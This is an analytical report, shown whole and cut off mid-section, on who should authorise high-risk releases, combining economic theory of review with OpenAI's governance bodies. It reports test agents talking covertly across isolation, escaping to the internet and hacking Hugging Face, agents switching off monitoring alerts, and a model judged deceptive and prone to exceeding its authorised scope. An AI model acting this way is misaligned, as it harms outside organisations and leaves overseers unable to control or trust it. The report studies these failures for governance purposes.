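# Who should authorise high-risk releases: operating units or senior review bodies

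## What it means to authorise a release, and what a second approval changes

Organisations that build or run dangerous things need a rule about who may expose other people to them. An AI company must decide who chooses when a new model goes on sale, a space agency must decide who clears a crew to fly, and a research funder must decide who lets an experiment on a dangerous virus begin. Some organisations leave the decision to the people who build or run the thing, while others also require the consent of a more senior group, inside or outside the organisation. Economists have argued about this choice for decades, mostly with ordinary firms in mind, and much of what they worked out also applies when mistakes harm people outside the organisation.

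A release here means any step that exposes people outside the deciding unit to a new risk. The operating unit is the team, division or agency that builds or runs what is released and answers for its schedule and results. A senior review body is a committee or office above or outside that unit that examines its proposal and can advise on it, approve it or stop it. Signing an agreement can matter as much as a launch. A company that makes a binding agreement to give outside testers early access to a frontier model (one at or near the highest level of capability at its time) limits what its own units may do later, so the question of who may authorise applies to the agreement too.

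### Four powers over a release

The word "oversight" covers different powers. The operating unit may ignore a body that can only recommend, but a body with the decision right can approve or reject a release, and its answer is binding. A veto is narrower because its holder can stop a release but cannot order one, so nothing goes out unless the operating unit wants it to. Someone may also have the power to reverse a decision afterwards, by withdrawing a product or grounding a fleet.

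*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides decisions into four steps: initiating a proposal, ratifying it, implementing it, and monitoring the results and handing out rewards. The same people typically initiate and implement. Where they do not bear most of the financial consequences, Fama and Jensen argued, organisations that survive give ratification and monitoring to others. Authorising a release is ratification, so a unit that both proposes and authorises a release combines two steps that, on this account, large companies keep apart.

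The power to reverse a release is sometimes an easier alternative to prior approval. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) used the term "contingent delegation" for an arrangement in which the subordinate starts without asking, and the superior may evaluate the activity later and stop it at some loss. In their example, the superior stands to gain either a little or a lot from a reversal, and the loss from reversing lies between the two, so she steps in only when a lot is at stake. This arrangement suits a release whose harm builds up slowly and stops when the activity stops. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall copies that other people have downloaded or a virus that has escaped.

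All these powers depend on referral, the step at which someone decides whether a case must go to the review body. A unit that controls referral can keep a release away from even a body with a full veto by classing the release as routine. A regulator may also give the company it regulates delegated authority, meaning that the company makes the decision but the regulator can take that right back.

### Seniority, separateness and independence

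A reviewer can be senior, be separate from the operating unit, and have a budget and timetable that the unit does not control. These are three different properties, though people often treat them as one. A chief executive is as senior as anyone in the company but is not separate from its operating units, because the chief executive answers for their schedules and results. An internal safety team with its own line of managers is separate, but may have no one senior enough to hold up a launch. A committee that is both senior and separate may still depend on the unit for test access and staff time, and may have to answer by a date the unit sets.

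Software engineers have taken the last of these problems more seriously than most. They call an outside check on whether software meets its requirements and its users' needs "independent verification and validation". NASA's *IV&V Services Overview* uses the definition of independence given by IEEE, a professional body for engineers that writes technical standards. Technical independence means the checkers use their own expertise to assess the work. Managerial independence means they belong to a separate organisation and choose what to test, how and when. Financial independence means the developers do not control the checkers' budget. NASA funds its own programme through its mission support directorate, but projects may also buy services directly, which gives them some room to influence the checkers. NASA adds that most projects think ordinary checking is enough and do not see what independence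 adds.

IEEE's definition of independence does not include seniority. The checkers report to decision makers such as programme managers, so a team can meet the definition in full and still only have the power to recommend.

### The arguments for each side

The best argument for letting the operating unit authorise a release is its knowledge of the system. Fama and Jensen used the term "specific information" for detailed information that is hard to transfer from one person to another. Engineers who have worked on a system for a year know which odd test results are harmless, and much of that knowledge gets lost in a briefing for a committee. Fama and Jensen thought that when only a few people have the relevant knowledge, it is efficient to let them both manage and control the decision. The unit can also act at once, which matters when delay does harm, for instance when a release fixes a dangerous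 fault. If a single manager signs, the manager and a committee cannot later blame each other for the decision.

However, the unit gets the credit for a launch on time, while much of the harm from a bad one falls on others. Fama and Jensen argued that when the same few people in a small organisation propose and approve decisions, ownership should largely be restricted to those people, so that they lose their own money when they are wrong. This remedy is not available for a release that could injure thousands of bystanders, because the managers responsible could not pay for the damage. Fama and Jensen also reasoned from which organisations survive, and considered only private organisations based on voluntary contracts. People who live near a laboratory have no such contract with it, so an industry may let its units decide and prosper for years without this being evidence that outsiders are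 safe.

A review body can have different incentives from the operating unit, since its members need not lose a bonus or a launch window when they say no. It can notice that two programmes share a fault, or that risks which seem small individually add up. Aghion and Tirole gave a version of this argument for firms, saying that headquarters should keep decisions that greatly affect other divisions, a division's future managers or the whole firm, because the division manager's preferred option is then likely to be bad for everyone else. A review body can also speak for people outside the organisation, but only if one of its members has the job of representing them. Seniority alone is not enough, since a company's board shares in the profits from a launch just as the unit does.

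The main objection is that the review body knows less than the operating unit and learns most of what it knows from the unit. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who fears being overruled also has a reason to withhold information, and that reason grows stronger as the two sides' aims diverge. A review body is therefore most useful when the unit wants something the body would not want, which is also when the unit gains most from telling it little. Still, the body's ignorance looks easier to fix than the unit's bad incentives, because an organisation can give a committee staff, access and time, at some expense, whereas it is much harder to make a unit indifferent to its own deadline.

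### What a second approval does to errors

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) made it possible to analyse the dispute by counting errors. Every decision-maker errs, and an organisation's structure determines how those errors combine. The paper compares two extremes. In a hierarchy, a proposal needs approval at every level, so any level can reject it. In a polyarchy, any one of several decision-makers can approve a proposal, so one that fails with the first can still pass with another. A hierarchy therefore makes fewer false approvals (releasing something it should have held back), while a polyarchy makes fewer false refusals (holding back something it should have released). Economists have since compared such predictions with the records of real lenders and fund managers.

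Requiring two approvals instead of one stops more harmful releases but also blocks more acceptable ones. Suppose, for illustration, that the operating unit and a reviewer each approve 90% of acceptable releases and 30% of harmful ones, and that they judge independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If both must approve, 81% of acceptable releases (0.9 × 0.9) and 9% of harmful ones (0.3 × 0.3) pass. If either approval is enough, a release is blocked only when both refuse it, so 99% of acceptable releases and 51% of harmful ones pass.

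| Arrangement | Acceptable releases that pass | Harmful releases that pass |
|---|---|---|
| The unit alone | 90% | 30% |
| Both must approve | 81% | 9% |
| Either approval suffices | 99% | 51% |
| Majority of three independent members | 97.2% | 21.6% |

Now suppose 5% of proposals are harmful, so that 1,000 proposals include 50 harmful ones and 950 acceptable ones. The unit alone would release 15 of the harmful ones. A second approval reduces that number to 4.5, preventing 10.5 false approvals. It also adds 85.5 false refusals, because the reviewer refuses a further 9% of the 950 acceptable proposals. That is about 8.1 additional false refusals for each false approval prevented, so the second approval is worthwhile only if the harm from a false approval is more than about 8.1 times the loss from a false refusal.

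For a release that could kill people, a break-even ratio of eight is easy to exceed. But the figure depends heavily on how common harmful proposals are. It falls to about 1.7 if they make up 20% of proposals and rises to about 42 if they make up 1%, because nearly all the proposals the reviewer refuses are then harmless. A dispute between a unit and its reviewers about whether review is worthwhile may really be about this base rate, which nobody can measure well when the harms are rare.

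Below the same ratio of 8.1, letting either party approve does better than leaving the decision to the unit alone. So in this example, if a second review added no expense or delay, a single approver would be the best arrangement only at exactly break-even. Single approvers remain in use because of that expense and delay.

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) extended the comparison to committees that vote, and asked how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given that each extra evaluation uses resources. With the same error rates as before, a majority vote among three independent members passes more of the acceptable releases and fewer of the harmful ones than the unit alone would, whereas a second veto can only make refusal more likely. The majority vote requires three evaluations instead of one.

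These results assume an independent reviewer, and a reviewer who reads the unit's own summary after the unit has announced its conclusion is not independent. Suppose the reviewer follows the unit half the time and judges for itself otherwise. Then 85.5% of acceptable releases pass (halfway between 90% and 81%), as do 19.5% of harmful ones (halfway between 30% and 9%). The extra refusals and the prevented harms both halve, so the break-even ratio stays at 8.1. Any benefit from review also halves, but the delay does not, because every proposal still waits its turn. If the total delay over the 1,000 proposals is as bad as 50 false refusals, the break-even ratio rises to about 12.9 with an independent reviewer and to about 17.7 with one who follows the unit half the time.

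In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook and colleagues (2020) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. The second nurse checked independently in only 36 cases (1.0%). In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. Checks took 6.4 minutes on average. Required checks had no significant association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), but the comparison is weak because only 231 of these doses went without a complete check. Where checking was optional, errors were less likely when nurses chose to do it (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may check more carefully when they choose to check, but they also chose which doses to check, and that could explain the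 difference.

Other evidence from hospital wards also gives little support to checks that are mainly a formality. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found thirteen studies, three of them of good quality, and only one of those three linked double-checking to fewer errors. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, another systematic review, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and see the first nurse's check only after finishing. A release committee could follow the same rule by reading the test results before the unit's recommendation. Because giving a dose is a routine act that takes minutes and a launch review may take weeks, the size of double-checking's effect may not be the same for releases.

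The unit may also check proposals less carefully when it knows a reviewer will check them too. Suppose it now approves 60% of harmful proposals while still approving 90% of acceptable ones. If the reviewer remains careful, 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of harmful proposals pass, twice as many as before. That is still fewer than the 30% that a careful unit working alone would let through, but the break-even ratio rises to about 14. If the reviewer relaxes to the same degree, trusting the unit's check, 36% pass, and the organisation would have been safer with one careful approver.

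In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could raise the risk they were meant to reduce. In his model of "shirking", a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards achieve nothing. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that nobody had data on the strength of the effect. If each new guard instead multiplies the others' effectiveness by 0.85, total protection climbs well above Sagan's peak and does not collapse at six guards. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three proposed mechanisms, but a simulation cannot supply the missing measurements. Even with Sagan's pessimistic figures, a second guard helps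 if guards fail independently, because two at 60% each give 84% protection, compared with 75% for one. Protection starts to decline with the third guard.

In theory, review could make a unit either less careful or more careful. In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer supervision reduces the subordinate's effort, because the subordinate gains less from working on a proposal that the boss is likely to replace with her own choice. They contrasted this with models of monitoring, in which both sides know in advance what counts as misconduct and more checking makes people behave better. Checking whether the unit ran the tests it promised fits the monitoring models, so it should make the unit more careful, whereas redoing the unit's whole judgement may make it less careful.

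### Formal and real authority

A reviewer who follows the unit's recommendation has, in Aghion and Tirole's terms, formal authority without real authority. Formal authority is the right to decide, while real authority is effective control over decisions, which goes to whoever has the information. In their model, a superior learns the projects' values with probability *E*, and a subordinate learns them with probability *e*. If the superior knows the values, she picks the project she likes best. If she doesn't, she accepts whatever the subordinate proposes, because choosing blind might be worse. The subordinate therefore gets his way with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. If he always learns the values and she learns them in one case in five, he controls 80% of the decisions, although she signs all of them.

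*E* may be low because a superior with too many units cannot study each proposal, and so endorses some that she would have refused. It may also be low because the decision is urgent, which leaves less time to investigate and makes a rubber stamp more likely. Aghion and Tirole mention company directors and outside members of thesis juries, who usually have to accept what is put before them if they get involved only once the document is finished. They also noticed that a subordinate whose project does not suit the superior might gain by submitting it late, though a superior who understands this may examine a late proposal more closely. A release committee that first sees the file in launch week will, like the thesis jury, usually have to accept it.

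An uninformed reviewer can sometimes protect herself by demanding proof. The superior in the basic model approves when in doubt because a typical proposal is worth something to her. Aghion and Tirole add a variant in which one of the possible projects would do her real damage and the subordinate can prove which one it is. She can then refuse to sign until he shows that his proposal is not the damaging one, which takes no expertise on her part. This works only where such proof exists. If the unit can offer only its own confidence, a reviewer who insists on proof will refuse nearly everything.

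Real authority is hard to observe from outside. Aghion and Tirole warned that the obvious measure, how often the reviewer overrules the unit, needs correcting for self-censorship, because people do not submit what they expect to be refused. A review body that has never refused a release may approve whatever it receives, or units may drop their worst ideas because they expect it to refuse them. Distinguishing these cases requires knowing what the unit withdrew or changed before the meeting, which organisations seldom publish.

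## OpenAI and Microsoft: a joint board, an advisory group and a board committee

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has put its models before three bodies. The Deployment Safety Board, which it shared with its investor Microsoft, had a veto. The internal Safety Advisory Group can only recommend. The Safety and Security Committee, made up of directors of the non-profit that controls the company, can halt a release. Even so, in several of the episodes below, a model reached the public or other people's computers without approval, either because none was required or because nobody asked for it.

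### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft sells products built on OpenAI's models, so either company could release the same model to the public. The Deployment Safety Board included representatives of both companies, and each needed its approval before deploying a model above a certain capability level, such as GPT-4. The companies published little about who sat on the board or what evidence it examined.

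The best-known lapse happened in India in 2022. Kevin Roose reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024) that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine there without the board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that the tests had included results from an early version of the model and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand. Kokotajlo also said that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch after learning of the tests, but that claim rests on his account.

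Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal added in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025) that OpenAI's independent directors heard about the lapse from an employee in a hallway. They had just left a six-hour board meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. The tests were small, and nobody has shown that they hurt anyone. Perhaps the people running a limited trial in one country did not think of it as a launch. But the joint board could veto only what the companies brought to it, and Microsoft did not bring it these tests until afterwards.

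Another reported lapse took place inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified about it in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), she said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip a safety board, and that he was not telling the truth. Hagey had earlier identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo and the board as the one OpenAI shared with Microsoft.

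Murati was under oath, but she gave one side of the conversation. A jury rejected Musk's suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). That suit concerned OpenAI's move away from its original form, so the verdict does not settle what Altman told Murati about the lawyers. If her account is right, it shows how weak a veto can be when the chief executive can declare a model exempt without having to persuade the board.

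### The Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI sets out its procedure in its Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025. The framework ranks dangerous capabilities, with "High" as a serious level and "Critical" above it. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety rules, describes OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as an internal body with members from different parts of the company, but does not name them.

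The group examines threat models, which are accounts of how a model could cause severe harm. For each important model, it also receives a Capabilities Report on what the model can do and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. The group then recommends what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. The board's committee can reverse that decision or order a different course.

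OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, went through these steps. The Future of Life Institute reports that the advisory group read the Capabilities Report and concluded that GPT-5-Thinking had reached the High level. The framework therefore required OpenAI to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. After outside testers had tried to defeat the safeguards, OpenAI's preparedness team described them in a Safeguards Report.

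So the group has more influence than the word "advisory" suggests. An executive who wants to launch without safeguards has to reject the group's finding. This is permitted but somewhat embarrassing, because OpenAI's employees can read summaries of the group's test results and recommendations, within limits of confidentiality. How often Altman has rejected the group's findings, if ever, would be better evidence of its real authority than the framework is.

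It is also unclear which of OpenAI's promises a regulator can enforce. In May 2026 the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier models, and with the European Union's code of practice. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign run by legal and advocacy groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says this is a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework that leaves out the advisory group's responsibility for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards suffice. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the new framework. If the campaign has read it correctly, the company could weaken its advisory group without breaking that framework.

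OpenAI's earlier launch of GPT-4o, in May 2024, reveals the most about the group's position. The Preparedness Framework was new at the time. The Washington Post, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it 'failed' its first test* (2024), reported that safety staff felt pressed to rush the new tests to meet the launch date, and that the company had sent launch party invitations before it knew the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of its preparedness team confirmed that the tests took place in a single week, and said that this was enough time.

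OpenAI confirmed the short timetable but disputed what it implied. A week may have been enough, and the report does not show that a longer test would have changed the decision. Still, anyone who found a problem that week would have had to ask the company to call off a launch it was already preparing to celebrate. An adviser needs stronger evidence to be heard at that point than before the company has set a date.

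### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee took its present form in September 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, listed four members: Zico Kolter, the chair and a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Senior managers were to brief the committee on safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with its concerns.

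OpenAI then reorganised in October 2025. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by a non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected, but agreed not to in return for conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the non-profit, not the company. It may require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model has passed the company's own risk thresholds.

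The memorandum states that the committee "has and will continue to have" this authority, so California mostly recorded an existing power. It also made that power harder to remove. OpenAI must tell the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority, and neither side can end the memorandum alone. The company and the non-profit also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security.

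That approval right sounds broader than a power to halt launches, but its scope is uncertain. Its wording refers to the committee's oversight of the "processes and practices" by which OpenAI develops and deploys models. This could mean every important model needs the committee's consent, or only that the committee approves the procedure and steps in when it sees fit. Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI has neither explained how it interprets the phrase nor published the contract. Under the looser reading, someone in the company would still decide which releases get the committee's attention.

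The conditions are also meant to address the problem that directors share in the profits from a launch. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that very capable AI benefits humanity, not the financial interests of stockholders. Kolter may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out a matching condition that, within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors, including Kolter, had to serve only on the non-profit's board.

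A commentator quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) expected the committee to have a "pretty active role", but thought the overlap between the two boards was an open question. By September 2026, Kolter was the only non-profit director who did not also sit on the company's board, according to Not For Private Gain. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards that summer, run companies that are notable OpenAI customers. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

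A legal duty to ignore profits is better than nothing, but it is hard to enforce because a director who wants to launch can nearly always say, and may well believe, that launching serves the mission. Directors who do not sit on the company's board are a more reliable protection, but the committee has few such directors.

It also appears to have little staff support. Its members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Under the memorandum, the company must lend the non-profit the people and resources it reasonably needs, and the non-profit's board decides what is reasonable if there is a dispute, so the non-profit could probably get staff if it asked. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the non-profit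 is a "grantmaking organization". This suggests he does not see the non-profit as an overseer, though he was answering a question about research staff and may not have meant to give a view on oversight.

### Two formal delays

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, again in Musk's lawsuit, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said it had also asked many other times for information or more data before its final review, and that these requests had themselves delayed models. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain, which quoted the transcript, took this as good evidence that OpenAI was honouring the condition on halting releases.

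This testimony is better evidence than is usually available about a body of this kind. The informal delays matter as much as the formal ones, because a committee that sends managers back for more data is not just approving what they submit. But the source is the committee's own chair, and the quoted testimony omits which models he meant, what worried the committee, how long the delays lasted and whether the models changed as a result. "Requested" is also an odd word for a body that can require delays. Perhaps the committee has never had to give an order because the company complies when asked, or perhaps it has asked only for delays that the company could easily accept.

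The public knows about these delays because a former investor sued. Aprill said companies are "not required to make very much public". In September 2026, the critics were still asking OpenAI to disclose when and how the committee had acted.

No public document shows a change in the committee's formal powers during 2026. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the non-profit's board in September, and Stokel-Walker describes him as only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to satisfy the requirement for a second separate director about a month before the deadline, but it does not by itself put him on the safety committee. Over the summer, OpenAI also said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation of a serious incident, which was a new task for it.

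### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what was meant to be a sealed environment. The models were working as agents, meaning each copy could take a series of actions on a computer without a person directing each one. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* noted that one of the two models was not available to the public.

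Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures and from press reports, and it is the sequence of a decision that nobody escalated far enough:

- From 12 May, agents that should have been isolated from one another were exchanging messages on an improvised board. A team at OpenAI noticed such messages that month but did not grasp what they meant.
- On 27 June, OpenAI's responders traced suspicious activity to the evaluation. They advised that stopping it "was not required".
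- On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which erased the message board, and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- The agents found another way to communicate within days, got back onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, taking more than 17,000 separate actions.

About 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 of them took part in the attack. They stole credentials, copied private code and gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, and it did so only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and gone to the police.

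This fell outside release approval in the company's ordinary sense of "release". Nobody was launching anything, and the procedure that runs from the two reports through the advisory group to the chief executive is built around deployment. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* observed that OpenAI's incidents with rogue agents came largely from internal evaluations and not from customers. Approval also tends to come after testing because the advisory group needs test results to judge a model, so it cannot wait for a full Capabilities Report before allowing the tests that produce it.

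A reviewer can approve the conditions of a test before knowing its results, including whether the test environment has a route to the internet and whether anyone is watching. OpenAI admitted that its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". A reviewer could have objected to that without knowing how capable the models were. By 7 July, the agents had already crashed a server, so restarting the evaluations then exposed outsiders to a risk that OpenAI had reason to suspect. For the purposes of this report, that makes the restart a release, whatever the company called it.

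OpenAI's rules did not clearly exclude such a case. The Preparedness Framework covers models that the company deploys internally, and the California Attorney General recorded that the committee's oversight extends to "model development" as well as deployment. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it had any part in the decision to resume. Responders and engineering teams made the known decisions, and they had the power to stop the tests but judged that they did not need to.

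This is an imperfect argument against leaving such decisions to the operating unit. The responders had the specific knowledge that is supposed to make local decisions good, but they still missed what the activity meant. A part-time committee reading a summary of a strange message board in June might have missed it too. The July restart supports the argument better, because a second group could have asked for proof that the agents could no longer get out and refused to approve the restart until it had some.

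### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI became more cautious after July. *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company slowed work on Astra, its next major model, in August because it could not rule out that the model had reached the Critical level in cyber capability. Fraza's *OpenAI призупинила тестування штучного інтелекту через нові ризики*, a Ukrainian report, said that Altman, commenting on the decision, promised the company would now demand stronger evidence that models stay aligned with human aims throughout training. Some Astra work already met the new rules, but much of it stayed on hold until it did.

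On 18 August OpenAI announced new safeguards and slower training, and promised to update the Preparedness Framework. It restarted its largest frontier training run ten days later. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra as the company's first Critical model. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in September with added safeguards.

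Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or his delegate had the authority to decide on the release. It is unclear whether the committee approved the release, asked for changes or only received a briefing. It may have done a lot in private, as it had with the two earlier delays.

The lack of a standard was a more definite problem. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model that reaches the Critical level, and it contains no safeguards for such models because OpenAI meant to add them before it had one. As of the campaign's September report, OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical without making that update. The company did name its protections, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and extra monitoring. These may have been good protections, but a review body judges a proposal most easily against a rule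 written beforehand, and the people who wanted to release Astra were also working out what a safe release required.

OpenAI had planned to release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but announced at the end of September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, explained that the model had improved on what she called laziness, the tendency to give up when a task gets hard. But it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what it had done (quoted in ITPro and in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) described the model as more prone to deception than earlier models.

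Jain announced and explained the decision, but she may not have made it. Jackson called it "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI decided without any government. Neither his commentary nor ITPro's report mentions the committee. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reported both the shelving and a halt in late September to the training of some of OpenAI's most advanced models. It is also unclear who ordered the halt. On the public evidence, the company and its executives made all of these decisions, and the committee's part in them is unknown.

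This is the best evidence in OpenAI's history for trusting the company with its own releases. It gave up a launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, when, as Jackson noted, some users were promising to move to a competitor. An operating unit that cared only about its schedule would not have done this. Jackson praised the decision but objected to OpenAI being the one to make it, because the financial incentive nearly always favours release and a competitor in the same position might go ahead.

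His objection seems right but incomplete, since the circumstances of the decision would weaken the evidence even without it. OpenAI made the decision within three months of the Hugging Face breach, while officials and journalists were watching the company closely. A refusal under those conditions shows little about what the company would do without a recent breach or such close scrutiny. Outsiders also cannot check whether the refusal was correct, because a model that nobody uses leaves no record of the harm it would have done.

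The refusal also covered only release to customers. OpenAI planned to keep using the same base model for later versions, and did not say whether it would continue testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Jain said the company wants development to be safe wherever it happens, but that "when we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar". A lower bar for internal use is hard to defend after July, because the people at Hugging Face were not users of the models that attacked them.

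### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's answer

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, whose office had agreed the memorandum a year earlier, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court, accusing it of unfair competition and of creating a public nuisance. The defendants also include the OpenAI Foundation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), so the non-profit that is supposed to oversee the company must also answer for the company's conduct.

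Several of Bonta's allegations concern how OpenAI made decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that his office called the breach "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reported his allegation that OpenAI kept testing stronger models despite evidence that it could not reliably contain them. He also said that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of earlier escapes while assuring the public of strict controls and constant oversight, and he blamed an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

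Bonta counted more than 80 times that OpenAI lost control of agents during testing, based on OpenAI's own reports to his office. The figure is not a count of confirmed attacks on outsiders. He also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. If that is right, a review body that relies on the company's monitoring could receive a reassuring report about a model that had interfered with that monitoring.

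OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from its instructions (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company would keep working with the attorney general.

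The complaint about being singled out has some merit, because Anthropic's and Meta's models also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Even Not For Private Gain acknowledged this, though it judged OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. But other companies' incidents are irrelevant to whether OpenAI should have restarted its tests on 7 July, and Pusateri's reported reply does not address that decision.

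No court has ruled on any of this, and the suit is not a finding that the Safety and Security Committee failed. The Associated Press account of the complaint does not mention the committee. The public learned of the two delays through a trial, and a trial in this case might establish what the committee's members knew.

### Outside evaluators

In the same week OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. They help it meet its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* set out the work:

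| Evaluator | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, in two assessments focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests after the main training |
| Goodfire | Models during training runs, to help find faults and improve alignment |

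Depending on the task, the evaluators may see unfinished versions of a model, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may question the engineers responsible. This is far more than a summary written for a committee would show, and much of it concerns training and internal monitoring, where the July breach arose. Apollo will also see records of behaviour that OpenAI flagged and of how the company intervened. If someone outside the responding team had been reading such records in June, they might have challenged the advice to carry on.

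None of the four is reported to have the power to delay a model or stop a test. Their independence also varies. Goodfire will publish its findings, but its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes it closer to a specialist contractor than to an inspector. Kolter's committee can stop a release but has no known staff to investigate one. OpenAI could send the evaluators' findings straight to the committee before managers write their recommendation, but it has not publicly said that it will.

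## Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta: executives who decide and boards that oversee

Anthropic leaves most release decisions to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer. Its board usually learns of a risk decision after the two have made it. OpenAI's safety committee has the formal power to halt a release, whereas Anthropic's policy requires consent from anyone outside management only when the case for release depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Google DeepMind and Meta also keep the decision inside the company.

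### From risk report to decision

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under the version dated 8 July 2026, the main document is a Risk Report, which covers what the company's models can do, how they might cause great harm, how well the company's protections work, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and write the draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to comment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the draft with the comments and "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow from it.

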